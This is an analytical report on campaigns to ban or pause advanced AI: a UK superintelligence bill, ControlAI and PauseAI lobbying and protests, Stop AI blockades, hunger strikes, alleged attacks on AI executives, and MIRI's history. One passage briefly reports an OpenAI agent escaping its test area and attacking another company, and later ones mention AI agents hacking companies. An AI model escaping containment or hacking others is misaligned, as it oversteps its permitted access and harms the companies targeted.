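It would be a crime to develop superintelligence, or help to develop it, intentionally or through reckless disregard of the risk. Deploying or operating it would also be a crime. An individual could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and its models and the equipment used to build them would usually be destroyed. The same penalties would apply to automated AI research.

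These rules would affect companies long before anyone built a superintelligence. Work designed to materially improve one of the listed skills would count as helping to develop superintelligence, whatever the intentions behind it. A security firm might therefore commit an offence by training an AI system to break into computers on its own, even if the aim was to help clients fix the weaknesses first. If a developer improved one of the skills without intending to, that would create a presumption of substantial risk. Prosecutors would still have to show that the developer had unreasonably disregarded the risk, but failure to take the official precautions could be enough to show this.

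Ahmed reported in July that an OpenAI agent had escaped its test area and attacked another company, so hacking ability of this kind already exists. If general models keep getting better at hacking as they get better at programming, the bill would stop much of the general AI development done in Britain. This is consistent with ControlAI's aims, since it accepts that a ban means slowing general AI, but the word "superintelligence" in the bill's title could mislead an MP about how soon the restrictions would apply.

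Ministers would decide many of the details. The Home Secretary would set the precautions and have to publish the reasons for them. Inspectors could enter business premises and test AI systems, and the Home Secretary could stop dangerous work for six months at a time, even if nobody had broken the law. Work done entirely abroad would be exempt. But work would count as British if a substantial part of the technical or organisational steps took place in the UK, so a company with researchers in London could not avoid the rules by renting computers abroad.

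Because most frontier development happens in other countries, the duty to negotiate matters more than the domestic ban. The government would have to seek a worldwide prohibition, hold a ministerial meeting on it every six months and report annually on its efforts. Sobel admits that his bill may not be enough on its own to secure an international agreement. He hopes it will make the government face the threat, and wants AI safety to be part of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

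The government rejected the bill on the day Sobel introduced it. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers did not consider the bill the "right approach" but were exploring narrower measures against national security risks. This was consistent with earlier answers, such as one in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which a minister says that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" and then points to the rules that already apply to AI. By July 2026, when asked about AI legislation, the government pointed to a "regulation for growth" bill, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

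Sobel's is a private member's bill, introduced by an individual MP. *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, from the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service, notes that such bills very rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) adds that MPs often use them to raise awareness. Without government support, Sobel's bill has almost no chance of passing, but it could still be useful to ControlAI if it led to a recorded vote.

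ControlAI has mostly briefed backbenchers, who can embarrass a government but cannot commit it to a policy, and this may help explain the refusal. The Torchbearer assessment counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry between late 2024 and late 2025, and about one with ControlAI. ControlAI has briefed the prime minister's office, and Miotti and colleagues plan to spend more time on the executive. The refusal is only weak evidence that information alone will not persuade ministers, because so few of them have had a briefing.

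### Canada, Germany and the United States

By mid-2026 ControlAI had briefed more than 300 lawmakers in four countries. About half were British.

| Country | Staff briefing lawmakers | Lawmakers briefed | Main public result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | About 3 | More than 150 | More than 125 signatures for binding regulation, two debates, an amendment and a bill |
| Canada | 1 | About 100 by May 2026 | Parliamentary hearings, and a statement calling for prohibition |
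| Germany | 1 | No separate figure | No separate figure |
| United States | About 1 | 18 members of Congress by May 2026, and staff in more than 90 offices | More than 100 briefings of members and staff |

Canada is the best evidence that the method works outside Britain. ControlAI's one employee there met about 100 lawmakers in nine months, and the Canadian Parliament held several hearings on AI risk. Six of the eight witnesses ControlAI names worked for ControlAI, MIRI or the Future of Life Institute, so the hearings are stronger evidence that the campaigns gained access to Parliament than that independent experts reached the same view.

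The Canadian statement also goes further than the British one. Its signatories want Canada to seek an international ban on superintelligence, under which countries would check that the others were complying. AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* names nine MPs and seven senators who signed, including the Liberals Steven Guilbeault and Jonathan Wilkinson and four Conservatives. Sixteen names from about 100 briefings is a much lower rate than in Britain, though the comparison is rough because the Canadian campaign is newer and one MP signed on behalf of all the Bloc Québécois members. A lower rate is still what one would expect if lawmakers found a ban harder to support than regulation, and each Canadian signature is stronger evidence of support for the ban ControlAI wants.

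The number of lawmakers briefed in Germany is harder to estimate. ControlAI reported in March 2026 that the number it had briefed in Canada and Germany combined had risen from about 50 to more than 100 in two months. Subtracting the figures for the other countries from the total leaves perhaps 30 for Germany, though every figure is a minimum and the dates differ.

In the United States, ControlAI had met 18 of the 535 members of Congress in person by May 2026. Most of its American contact has been with staff, who can advise a member but can't take a public position on the member's behalf. It asks Congress for a global prohibition from the start, and refuses to support measures that don't reduce extinction risk, such as a moratorium on data centres. This refusal may alienate allies in Congress whose main complaint is about data centres.

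## Local groups and protests: PauseAI

PauseAI relies mostly on volunteers, many of whom had never campaigned before, whereas ControlAI lobbies with a handful of paid staff. By mid-2026 PauseAI had more than fifteen national groups, and da Rui and Fournes reported that about 200 people applied to volunteer every month. Its plan depends on how many of those people stay, learn to lobby and bring in others.

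### From newcomer to organiser

A software developer described how he got involved in PauseAI in a comment on da Rui and Fournes's post. He had learned about AGI from podcasts in 2025. In January 2026 he came across Connor Leahy's talk from PauseAI's first training conference and joined PauseAI's Discord chat server. Volunteers there welcomed him and invited him to online meetings. A month later he went to the second conference, in Brussels, where for the first time he met people in person who shared his worry. He then quit his job and has volunteered full-time since March.

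Few newcomers can go that far that fast, and people who drop out rarely comment on fundraising posts. The developer's story also only partly fits PauseAI's ideas about recruitment, because he came in through a video and only later met people there whom he trusted. Da Rui and Fournes expect people to join mainly because someone they trust has joined. They cite the sociologist Damon Centola, who found that people take up demanding or controversial behaviour after repeated contact with several others they trust.

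The next step for most recruits is a local group. In Germany, a volunteer who manages local groups full-time looks for a possible leader in a city, plans the first event with that person, and travels there to help hand out flyers. The new group joins a monthly call, and the national chapter tracks its results and suggests topics for meetings. The chapter also tries to keep the group going if its leader leaves. Some early groups ended because one or two people became busy or moved away.

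PauseAI UK mainly asks its local groups to give a standard introductory talk to as many audiences as they can find, lobby local politicians, and help people get to protests. Volunteers can also pick up tasks or start their own projects on Catalyse, an online platform the chapter built.

PauseAI trains its more active volunteers at conferences called PauseCons. About 60 people came to the first one, in London in June 2025, where they took lessons in advocacy and AI governance, handed out flyers and held a protest. Didier Coeurnelle, who took part, initiated and paid for the next one listed here, in Brussels in February 2026, which about 80 people from fifteen countries attended. Within weeks, some of them had founded PauseAI Belgium and others had started a group of volunteer lawyers to explore suing governments for neglecting AI risk. PauseAI chose which successes to list, and people keen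 enough to travel to a training weekend might have done some of this anyway.

Lobbying is harder for beginners. A volunteer in Australia spent about six hours on a first email to a politician, and called the meeting that followed "woeful". PauseAI Australia now gives people sample emails and compares the replies they get. An experienced volunteer can join someone's first meeting or go in their place. One volunteer in Tasmania was offered a meeting after a single letter to an MP, and asked a more experienced colleague to attend instead.

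This is sensible because lack of practice limits volunteer lobbyists, but it means that a few people do most of the briefing. PauseAI Germany has concentrated this work the most, with one main lobbyist handling its contacts with politicians. The chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament. That is probably more than ControlAI's one employee in Germany had briefed by then, although the two groups work closely together and may be counting some of the same meetings.

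At the last stage, volunteers lead others. PauseAI wants chapter leaders to teach the people around them instead of doing the work for them, a method that da Rui and Fournes trace to the civil rights organiser Ella Baker. PauseAI France started ten local groups in the first half of 2026, so the method can work. But PauseAI has not published how many of its 200 monthly applicants get this far. The best indication is Joseph Miller's 2026 estimate that in Britain about 20 people did more than three hours a month of work behind the scenes and about 100 came to events fairly reliably when asked. Da Rui and Fournes also say newcomers already arrive faster than the organisation as a whole can take them in, so the number of applications is a poor guide to future growth.

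### From a Discord server to a federation

Meindertsma started PauseAI in 2023 with a Discord server and weekly calls. Volunteers who met there set up groups in their own countries, largely as they saw fit. Eventually about twenty people shared the leadership, and a different mix of them attended each meeting.

In December 2025, leadership passed to a small paid executive team under Fournes, which reports to a board that includes Meindertsma. Senior volunteers and chapter leaders now give advice through a council. Staff record decisions in a shared database, and their rule is that anything not written down does not count.

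The national groups now belong to a federation with a charter. Each group adopts PauseAI's values, mission statement, public positions and messaging guidance, and a code of conduct that every member signs. It can add to these documents but not contradict them, and it decides almost everything else itself. Local groups pass press enquiries to their national team, which passes the important ones to the global communications director.

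Chapters use PauseAI's name under a licence that the global organisation can withdraw. The global organisation also wants to own the chapters' web domains and social media accounts, so that any chapter losing its licence would also lose its audience. It had not finished arranging this by mid-2026.

The licence is a good safeguard against a small chapter that sets its own direction. It would be much harder to use against a large one, because the members could carry on under another name and PauseAI would lose them. Persuasion will probably matter more than the licence. At one meeting of chapter representatives, for example, an Australian director presented a volunteer's idea for ethical investment guidelines that would consider AI risk. Within minutes, a representative with experience of climate campaigns warned that companies could exploit such a scheme by setting up a sham industry body,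 and gave examples from greenwashing.

The federation needs staff, and PauseAI was short of money. In mid-2026 Fournes expected a new donation to fund the team for two months beyond October. If the money ran out, he said, PauseAI would go back to being run by volunteers. A director of PauseAI Australia thought the chapter would keep working either way. There is little evidence yet that the new structure achieves more than the old one. Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that PauseAI's most visible successes of early 2026 were mostly the work of chapters, which had planned them before the reorganisation.

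### PauseAI US

Holly Elmore's PauseAI US is not part of the federation. An employee said its top priority was getting volunteers across the country to meet congressional staff in their home districts. It is better known, at least within AI safety, for Elmore's combative social media posts. She says publicly that it is morally wrong to work for an AI company. According to one critic, she has written that her "tweets do represent the worldview PauseAI US is trying to evince".

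In the comments on da Rui and Fournes's post, the critic objected to attacks on individuals. Elmore had repeatedly criticised the critic for attending a conference that Anthropic employees also attended, and had made comparisons with supporters of slavery. The critic said such attacks made it hard for others in AI safety to work with PauseAI US, and had unsuccessfully asked both organisations to oppose them.

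Alvaro Cuba, the development director of PauseAI US, replied that some scepticism is valuable because people who join AI companies otherwise hear little but praise on social media. That is a reasonable defence of telling people their work is wrong, but it does not address the complaint about personal attacks, as another commenter pointed out to one of Cuba's colleagues.

Da Rui and Fournes said at the start of their post that PauseAI US was a separate organisation. The critic doubted that this would help, since people will judge two groups with almost the same name together. The critic is probably right, and PauseAI's charter doesn't help because it doesn't apply to PauseAI US. PauseAI has since disendorsed PauseAI US. People who follow the movement closely will have noticed, but a congressional office may never hear about it.

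### Conferences, statements and campaigns

The table lists PauseAI's main activities up to November 2026. The figure for the November march comes from *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, an article in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS, and the other figures come from PauseAI.

| Date | Activity | Size |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | First protest, in Brussels | A handful of people |
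| June 2025 | Training conference in London | About 60 volunteers |
| August 2025 | Open letter to Google DeepMind | More than 60 UK politicians signed |
| February 2026 | Conference at the European Parliament | 8 members of the Parliament attended |
| February 2026 | London march with Pull the Plug | About 300 people |
| Early 2026 | Campaign around the AI summit in India | 12 national groups, and thousands of emails to politicians in 14 countries |
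| By mid-2026 | German statement on red lines for AI | 152 professors signed |
| By mid-2026 | French part of a campaign on AI and jobs | More than 1,000 emails and 3 simultaneous demonstrations |
| November 2026 | London march by PauseAI UK | About 1,000 people |

PauseAI recruited Ondřej Kolář, a Czech member of the European Parliament, to co-host its conference there, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell to give the main speech. The panel speakers came from four political families. Eight members were in the audience, about 1 per cent of the Parliament, so the conference was more useful for making contacts than as a sign of support.

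The German professors signed a call for their government to support red lines, meaning limits that AI must not cross. This is milder than demanding a pause, and as with ControlAI's British statement, some signatories may not support what the organisers ultimately want.

The India campaign was PauseAI's first attempt to get its chapters to do the same thing at the same time. Da Rui and Fournes consider it a successful test, and it did succeed as a test of coordination, but it put only modest pressure on politicians. A few thousand emails from twelve national groups would average a few hundred per group, while people using ControlAI's tools had sent more than 160,000 messages by January 2026.

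PauseAI UK has also had mixed results in Parliament. In October 2025 it screened a documentary there about a Californian AI bill, and two MPs, one peer and four or five staffers came. It did better in December with a debate in Westminster Hall, where MPs can discuss a subject without voting on a law. The group proposed the debate, sent a memo to every MP and drafted parts of some speeches. Miller believes three MPs used its notes.

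### The alliance with Pull the Plug

PauseAI organised the London march of 28 February 2026 with Pull the Plug, a group that focuses on harm AI is already doing. Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, had set up Pull the Plug a few months earlier. The group's complaints in *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* include misinformation, surveillance, the use of copyrighted work and damage to the environment. Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public would deliberate and make legally binding decisions on how companies may develop AI.

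In a press release on the day, PauseAI (2026) said the marchers wanted the heads of AI companies to support a pause publicly. The coalition also asked ministers to carry out the decisions of binding citizens' assemblies and called for a global pause on frontier research, according to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026). Those two demands could conflict, because an assembly could decide against a pause. PauseAI would then have to oppose a decision it had helped to make binding.

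The marchers walked from OpenAI's offices through King's Cross, past Meta and Google DeepMind. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that many were worried about data centres, or about AI companies using artists' work. The people the reporter asked about that week's dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon hadn't been following it. The march had therefore reached well beyond the usual audience for AI safety. Fournes told the crowd that people with very different concerns had all come to the same conclusion, to slow down.

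PauseAI overstated how far the marchers agreed. After the march, they held their own discussion, modelled on a citizens' assembly. Da Rui and Fournes claim that people who had come because of present harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". A participant disputed this in the comments, saying that people sat at tables of about eight and shared their worries before one person read out a combined list. As far as this participant could tell, nobody changed their mind, and the organisers had agreed on the demand for a pause before the march began. The participant's account is more convincing, partly because Transformer also describes an event where people discussed their fears in small groups and were free to disagree.

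The same participant complained that PauseAI's speaker never mentioned extinction. Transformer reports that PauseAI's leaders did speak about existential risk, but the group had more than one speaker. The participant may have been describing a speech in which Irina Tavera, PauseAI's organising director, talked about autonomous weapons.

By the end of the year the two groups were marching separately. On 21 November PauseAI UK led about 1,000 people from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street to call for a treaty. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion led hundreds of people along the same route two weeks later. They demanded state controls on AI and on the growth of data centres. Marching alone made PauseAI's demand easier to understand, and PauseAI still drew more people than the coalition had in February.

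### Recruits with other grievances

PauseAI also has to deal with differences among its members. One director guessed that about half of the Australian chapter's recruits care much less about extinction than about other complaints. The guess covers only one small chapter, but it is plausible because data centres and job losses are easier to see than a future superintelligence.

PauseAI Australia accepts these recruits but keeps its core message to politicians and journalists focused on extinction. When somebody brings up data centres, its volunteers try to stick to the facts and then steer the conversation back to extinction.

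PauseAI UK is more willing to talk about other harms. It presents job losses, autonomous weapons and extinction as a single range of dangers that grow as AI becomes more powerful, and hopes that people who start with one will come to worry about the next. It thinks its name will stop anyone from watering down its demand. The name does fix the demand but leaves the reason for it open, and that reason would matter a great deal during a pause, when governments had to decide what developers must prove before resuming development.

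### Do the protests double every seven months?

PauseAI UK says its protests have roughly doubled in size every seven months, and its hopes for a mass movement depend on such growth continuing. The estimate compares a protest of about 20 people in November 2023 with the march of about 300 in February 2026. That is a fifteenfold increase, or just under four doublings, at about seven months each.

Other choices of protest, or other counts of the same protest, give different answers.

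| From | To | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people, November 2023 | 300 people, February 2026 | 7 months |
| 20 people, November 2023 | 150 people, February 2026 (PauseAI's half of the march) | 9½ months |
| 2 people, earlier in 2023 | 300 people, February 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| 20 people, November 2023 | 1,000 people, November 2026 | 6½ months |
| 75 people, June 2025 | 1,000 people, November 2026 | 4½ months |
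| 300 people, February 2026 | 1,000 people, November 2026 | 5 months |
| 500 people, February 2026 (Pull the Plug's count) | 1,000 people, November 2026 | 9 months |

The starting figure of 20 people matters a lot because it is so small. If 30 people had come, the doubling time up to February 2026 would be more than eight months. The figure probably refers to the protest at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023, which *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023) announced beforehand. Miller recalled in an interview for *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) that he and one other person had held PauseAI UK's first protest earlier that year, outside Google DeepMind's office. Counting from those two people makes the growth look much faster, but any group that begins with two people and survives will have grown quickly at first.

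The count for February 2026 is uncertain too. The figure of 300 is an estimate of the crowd at its largest, and Pull the Plug put the total for the whole day at 500. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), a volunteer remembered "thousands". PauseAI's share is also a guess. Its own page had 227 sign-ups, and about 75 people came to a protest in June 2025 after more than 100 signed up. At a similar rate, PauseAI would have brought up to 170 people to the march. Miller thinks 150 is slightly too low, because many people came to support both groups.

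Attendance at the protests in between did not double steadily. About 20 people came in May 2024, the same as six months before, and the next protest, in February 2025, was unusually small. Doubling every seven months would have brought nearly 140 people in June 2025, but about 75 came, or only "a few dozen" according to Transformer. Nearly all the growth has therefore happened since the middle of 2025.

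Miller said the February 2025 protest was small because he had been busy and had put far less work into it. He added that turnout always depends heavily on how much work goes into organising. The figures therefore partly reflect the effort of PauseAI's staff and volunteers, as well as public concern. Miller also said he had never meant seven months as an exact number. His main point was that the protests were growing at an increasing rate.

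The November 2026 march supports that more modest claim. About 1,000 people came, without Pull the Plug as a co-organiser. PauseAI UK had aimed for at least 600 at its next big protest, and about 720 would have come if attendance had kept doubling every seven months from 300. The count could be PauseAI's own, since Mills cites PauseAI for the claim that the march was its largest yet, but even if the count was considerably exaggerated, the march was larger than February's.

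Much of the increase may be due to events in September. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reports that protesters gathered at Downing Street days after Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, said there was a more than 10 per cent chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade. There had also been news of AI agents hacking companies. Foot writes that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's campaign within days. Miller said the group had grown fairly steadily until then, and "then suddenly last week it has all completely changed".

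This was close to the kind of moment PauseAI had been preparing for, and it is an early test of whether the group can keep the supporters such a moment brings. Two months later, about 1,000 people marched in London. If at least 20,000 had signed up, at most one in twenty of them marched, and some of the marchers were surely members who had joined earlier. Many of the new supporters may live too far from London to attend, so the march does not show how many have left. Turnout at PauseAI's protests in 2027 will be better evidence of how many have stayed, particularly if alarming news about AI is scarcer in the weeks before them.

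## Blockades, hunger strikes and marches on AI companies

While PauseAI's lawful protests mainly target politicians, other campaigners pressure AI companies directly. Stop AI has blocked OpenAI's doors, two men went on hunger strike outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a coalition called Stop the AI Race has marched on company offices in San Francisco.

### Stop AI's blockades and the trial

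Stop AI meant its blockades as a nuisance that would draw public attention. The best-documented one took place on 22 February 2025. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, protesters chained the front door of an OpenAI office and sat down in front of it. OpenAI called the police, who offered to let the protest continue a few feet away on the public pavement. The protesters refused to move, and officers cited them. It was a Saturday, when few staff were likely to be at work, so the blockade probably did more to publicise Stop AI than to disrupt OpenAI's work.

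The court case brought more publicity. Prosecutors planned to try Stop AI's founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, together with Wynd Kaufmyn, a former college professor. In November 2025 a member of the defence team served Sam Altman a subpoena on stage at a San Francisco theatre. Particle.news' *OpenAI Protest Leader Jailed as Stop AI Trial Delayed in San Francisco* reports that a judge left the trial judge to decide whether Altman had to testify. By then the trial had been delayed, Kirchner had disappeared, and Reichstadter was in jail for allegedly breaking an order to stay away from OpenAI.

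Kaufmyn, 68, was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. She was ready to go to jail if it helped spread the group's warnings, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. In 2026 a jury found her guilty of four misdemeanours, including trespassing and unlawful assembly. The judge then dismissed, on free-speech grounds, the charge of interfering with a business. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* gives the sentence as 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, and fines she could work off with 128 hours of community service. She also had to stay 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters, an order her lawyer planned to challenge.

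The verdict surprised Kaufmyn because the computer scientist Stuart Russell had testified as an expert witness, and she said it made her "disappointed in humans". But the jurors had to decide whether she had broken the law, and they could have believed everything Russell told them about AI and still convicted her. The verdict is therefore weak evidence of how ordinary people judge the risk.

The blockades have not brought Stop AI many recruits. Its plan requires about 12 million Americans to protest actively, but only about 20 people came to the press conference where it announced the sentence. In April 2026 one of its leaders told Goldman that it was still concentrating on the companies' headquarters. By the time of the sentence it was turning to San Francisco's city government because, Kaufmyn said, "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". She hoped to start with the president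 of the city's Board of Supervisors, whom she has known for years. This approach is much closer to what PauseAI and ControlAI do.

### The hunger strikes

In September 2025 Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi began one outside Google DeepMind's office in London. Reichstadter delivered a letter urging Dario Amodei to stop developing frontier AI immediately. Trazzi asked Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to promise publicly to release no new frontier models if rival companies made the same promise. Neither company immediately answered reporters' questions, according to Particle.news' *Hunger strikes at Anthropic and DeepMind push for coordinated pause*. Futurism later reported that Reichstadter's strike lasted 30 days.

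A hunger strike harms only the striker, and a month without food makes the striker's sincerity hard to doubt. It can still fail if its target would lose too much by giving in. Anthropic would have had to stop alone while its competitors carried on, whereas Hassabis could have accepted Trazzi's request without falling behind anyone.

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said he would be open to a conditional pause, and Amodei said he would "figure something out" if only he and Hassabis were in the race. The organisers, Stop The AI Race, point out that a conditional pause had been the main demand of the DeepMind protest. But Hassabis made no commitment, and there is no evidence that he had the hunger strike of four months earlier in mind.

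### Stop the AI Race

Trazzi then campaigned for the idea with a march in San Francisco. The marchers demanded that the head of every major AI company publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other major lab in the world credibly did the same. This went further than his request to Hassabis, which had covered only releases and would have let a company keep building stronger models for its own use. The immediate cause of the march was Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop the promise to pause from its responsible scaling policy.

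Company leaders say they cannot slow down because competitors would overtake them, and the demand for a conditional promise removes that excuse. Companies would also risk little by making the promise, since a single refusal anywhere would release all the others. The promise would solve the problem if each company wanted to stop and only feared stopping alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a harder situation, in which each company does best by continuing after the others have stopped. A promise is then worth little without inspections to catch cheats. Campaigners acknowledge this difficulty by including the word "credibly" in the demand, but the word does not resolve it.

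A narrow demand is easier to support. The writer Robin Sloan joined the July march because its demand was so precise, and said he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general (Sloan, 2026, *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*). The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Trazzi quoted, estimated that half the participants came from AI safety and half from other groups, such as opponents of data centres.

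| Date in 2026 | Planned route | Demand | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday 21 March | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | Company heads promise a conditional pause | 189, according to the event page |
| Saturday 11 July | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | The same | "Hundreds" |
| Thursday 17 September | OpenAI, Anthropic, City Hall | The city declares an AI emergency and enforces a pause | About two dozen |

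The March attendance figure comes from Stop The AI Race and is probably based on online registrations rather than a count in the street. Nate Soares of MIRI was among the speakers and supporters, and Stop AI took part. The July protest involved 13 groups. Trazzi expected about 200 people, and *Photos* (Hunter, 2026) reported hundreds.

The September figure comes from Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, a KTVU television report. Nobody has established why so few people came, but the way the march was organised explains much of it. Trazzi (2026), in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, called it a "rapid-response" protest and announced it on that forum two days beforehand. The September march started at nine on a weekday morning. The organisers held the July march on a Saturday afternoon and had been publicising it since before its original date of 27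 June. Three rallies were also planned for the September morning, so a reporter at one could have missed people at another.

Another weekday protest supports this explanation. On Tuesday 20 October, about two dozen people rallied outside OpenAI as part of a walkout in 50 American cities, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). A new non-profit called Irreplaceable organised it, and someone from Stop the AI Race spoke.

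Waning concern about AI is a less likely explanation, because tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's campaign that same month. The new demand may have put some people off, because a city could enforce a pause only within its own limits and a company could move the work elsewhere. The company heads had also become less obvious opponents. Barmann (2026) noted in *Tuesday Morning Topline* that Amodei had just endorsed slowing down.

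By then the companies had moved closer to the marchers' view, but they had not made the promise the marchers wanted. In late July Axios reported that AI leaders increasingly thought a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that none thought they could slow down alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to support an international means of slowing development. In September both Altman and Amodei called for governments to step in. Trazzi had already objected that a chief executive who merely expects to pause has committed to nothing, and calling for government action does not commit a company to pause either. Little of this change in tone can be credited to the marches; Axios attributes it to a summer of unsettling advances in AI.

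### Threats and violence

Two people who had been in contact with the protest groups have since been accused of violence or threats. Neither had been convicted as of the latest reports.

In November 2025 Kirchner allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, one of Stop AI's leaders, during a dispute in which Kirchner reportedly suggested abandoning non-violence. Stop AI expelled him, blocked his access to its funds and told the police that he might be a danger to AI developers. On 21 November its members found his home unlocked and empty. They warned the security teams of AI companies, and OpenAI told staff to shelter in place. Callers told police that he had threatened to murder people, but Stop AI said in a statement, quoted in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, that it knew of no specific threat. Also on 21 November, a court issued a warrant for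 him because he had missed a hearing about the blockades. He was still missing in April 2026.

In the second, more serious case, someone tried to firebomb Altman's home in San Francisco on 10 April 2026. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of the attack and of threatening to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and kill the people inside. They say he carried a document with the names and addresses of AI executives. In May he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson (Newsday, 2026). He also faces federal charges. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack. In July, Rodríguez (2026) reported in *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* that a preliminary hearing was set for 19 August.

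His known links to the campaigns are slight. PauseAI said he had joined its public Discord server two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. One, from December 2025, read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Stop AI said he had introduced himself on its forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He was told firmly that it would, and he stopped posting. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. These accounts come from the groups themselves, which had a strong incentive to play down the connection, but Goldman reports no evidence of a closer one.

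Critics blame the campaigns' message more than their membership rules. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long followed these groups, told Goldman that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against grouping campaigners for regulation with violent extremists, and thought ignoring people's concerns could also cause resentment. Weiss-Blatt's worry is reasonable, because someone who is told that everyone will soon die may conclude that anything is justified. But a single case in which the defence cites psychosis cannot show how often this happens. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, argued that the attack made peaceful organising more important, since it gives people "something other than violence to do".

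Threats against AI companies also come from people with grievances other than extinction risk. Ellis, Elinson and Li report in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (2026) that San Francisco police have responded to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. One man who allegedly threatened the families of Anthropic's staff had applied for a job there and accused the company of theft.

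### Whether radicals help or harm moderates

Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. It may make moderate groups look reasonable by comparison or discredit everyone who shares the cause.

The best experimental evidence suggests that one group's radical tactics can increase support for a more moderate group in the same movement. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement. They supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, even though the description of the moderate group stayed the same. Radical demands alone had no such effect. If this holds for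 AI, Stop AI's blockades could increase support for PauseAI, but Stop AI's demand to destroy existing models would not.

*Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson, Rogers and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,415 people in Britain, taken before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway, in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from about 50 to 53 per cent. The protest may not have caused the whole increase, because the study had no comparison group that missed the protest and a United Nations climate summit was under way at the time.

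Extreme tactics can increase support for moderate groups while reducing support for the cause. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on several movements. People supported a movement less when it used extreme tactics such as blocking highways, and in most of the experiments they also became less sympathetic to its aims.

These results apply only partly to AI. Friends of the Earth was already well known in Britain, and people were unlikely to confuse it with Just Stop Oil. PauseAI and Stop AI are obscure and have similar names, and after the attack on Altman's home both had to answer questions about the same suspect. People need to be able to tell the two groups apart before they can prefer the milder one. The M25 protests also affected huge numbers of drivers and led the national news, while most people have probably never heard of a blockade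 at OpenAI. Stop AI may be too small at present to help or hurt PauseAI much, unless someone connected with Stop AI commits serious violence.

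## MIRI's turn to the public and its book

MIRI took up campaigning only after its earlier plans had failed. At first Yudkowsky and his co-founders, Brian and Sabine Atkins, wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed a more intelligent machine would be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong. From about 2003 the institute worked on alignment, the problem of making an AI system want what its designers intend. It tried several kinds of research, ending with an engineering-heavy programme that began in 2017. In December 2020 Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, wrote that this programme had "largely failed".

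MIRI had no replacement for it. On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published a post announcing a new strategy of "death with dignity", in which he wrote that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve alignment, or even try very hard. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes the post as ostensibly an April Fool's joke.

### Why research looked too slow

MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, by its chief executive Malo Bourgon, explains how the institute moved to public campaigning. During 2023, its staff became even less hopeful about research and slightly more hopeful about governments.

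GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some people at MIRI more than they expected. Most of its researchers took part in a poll that autumn, and their median guess was that AGI would arrive in nine years. That did not seem like enough time, because they thought the field had made little progress on the hard parts of alignment and that most of the field's researchers were working on something else or had assumed the difficulties away.

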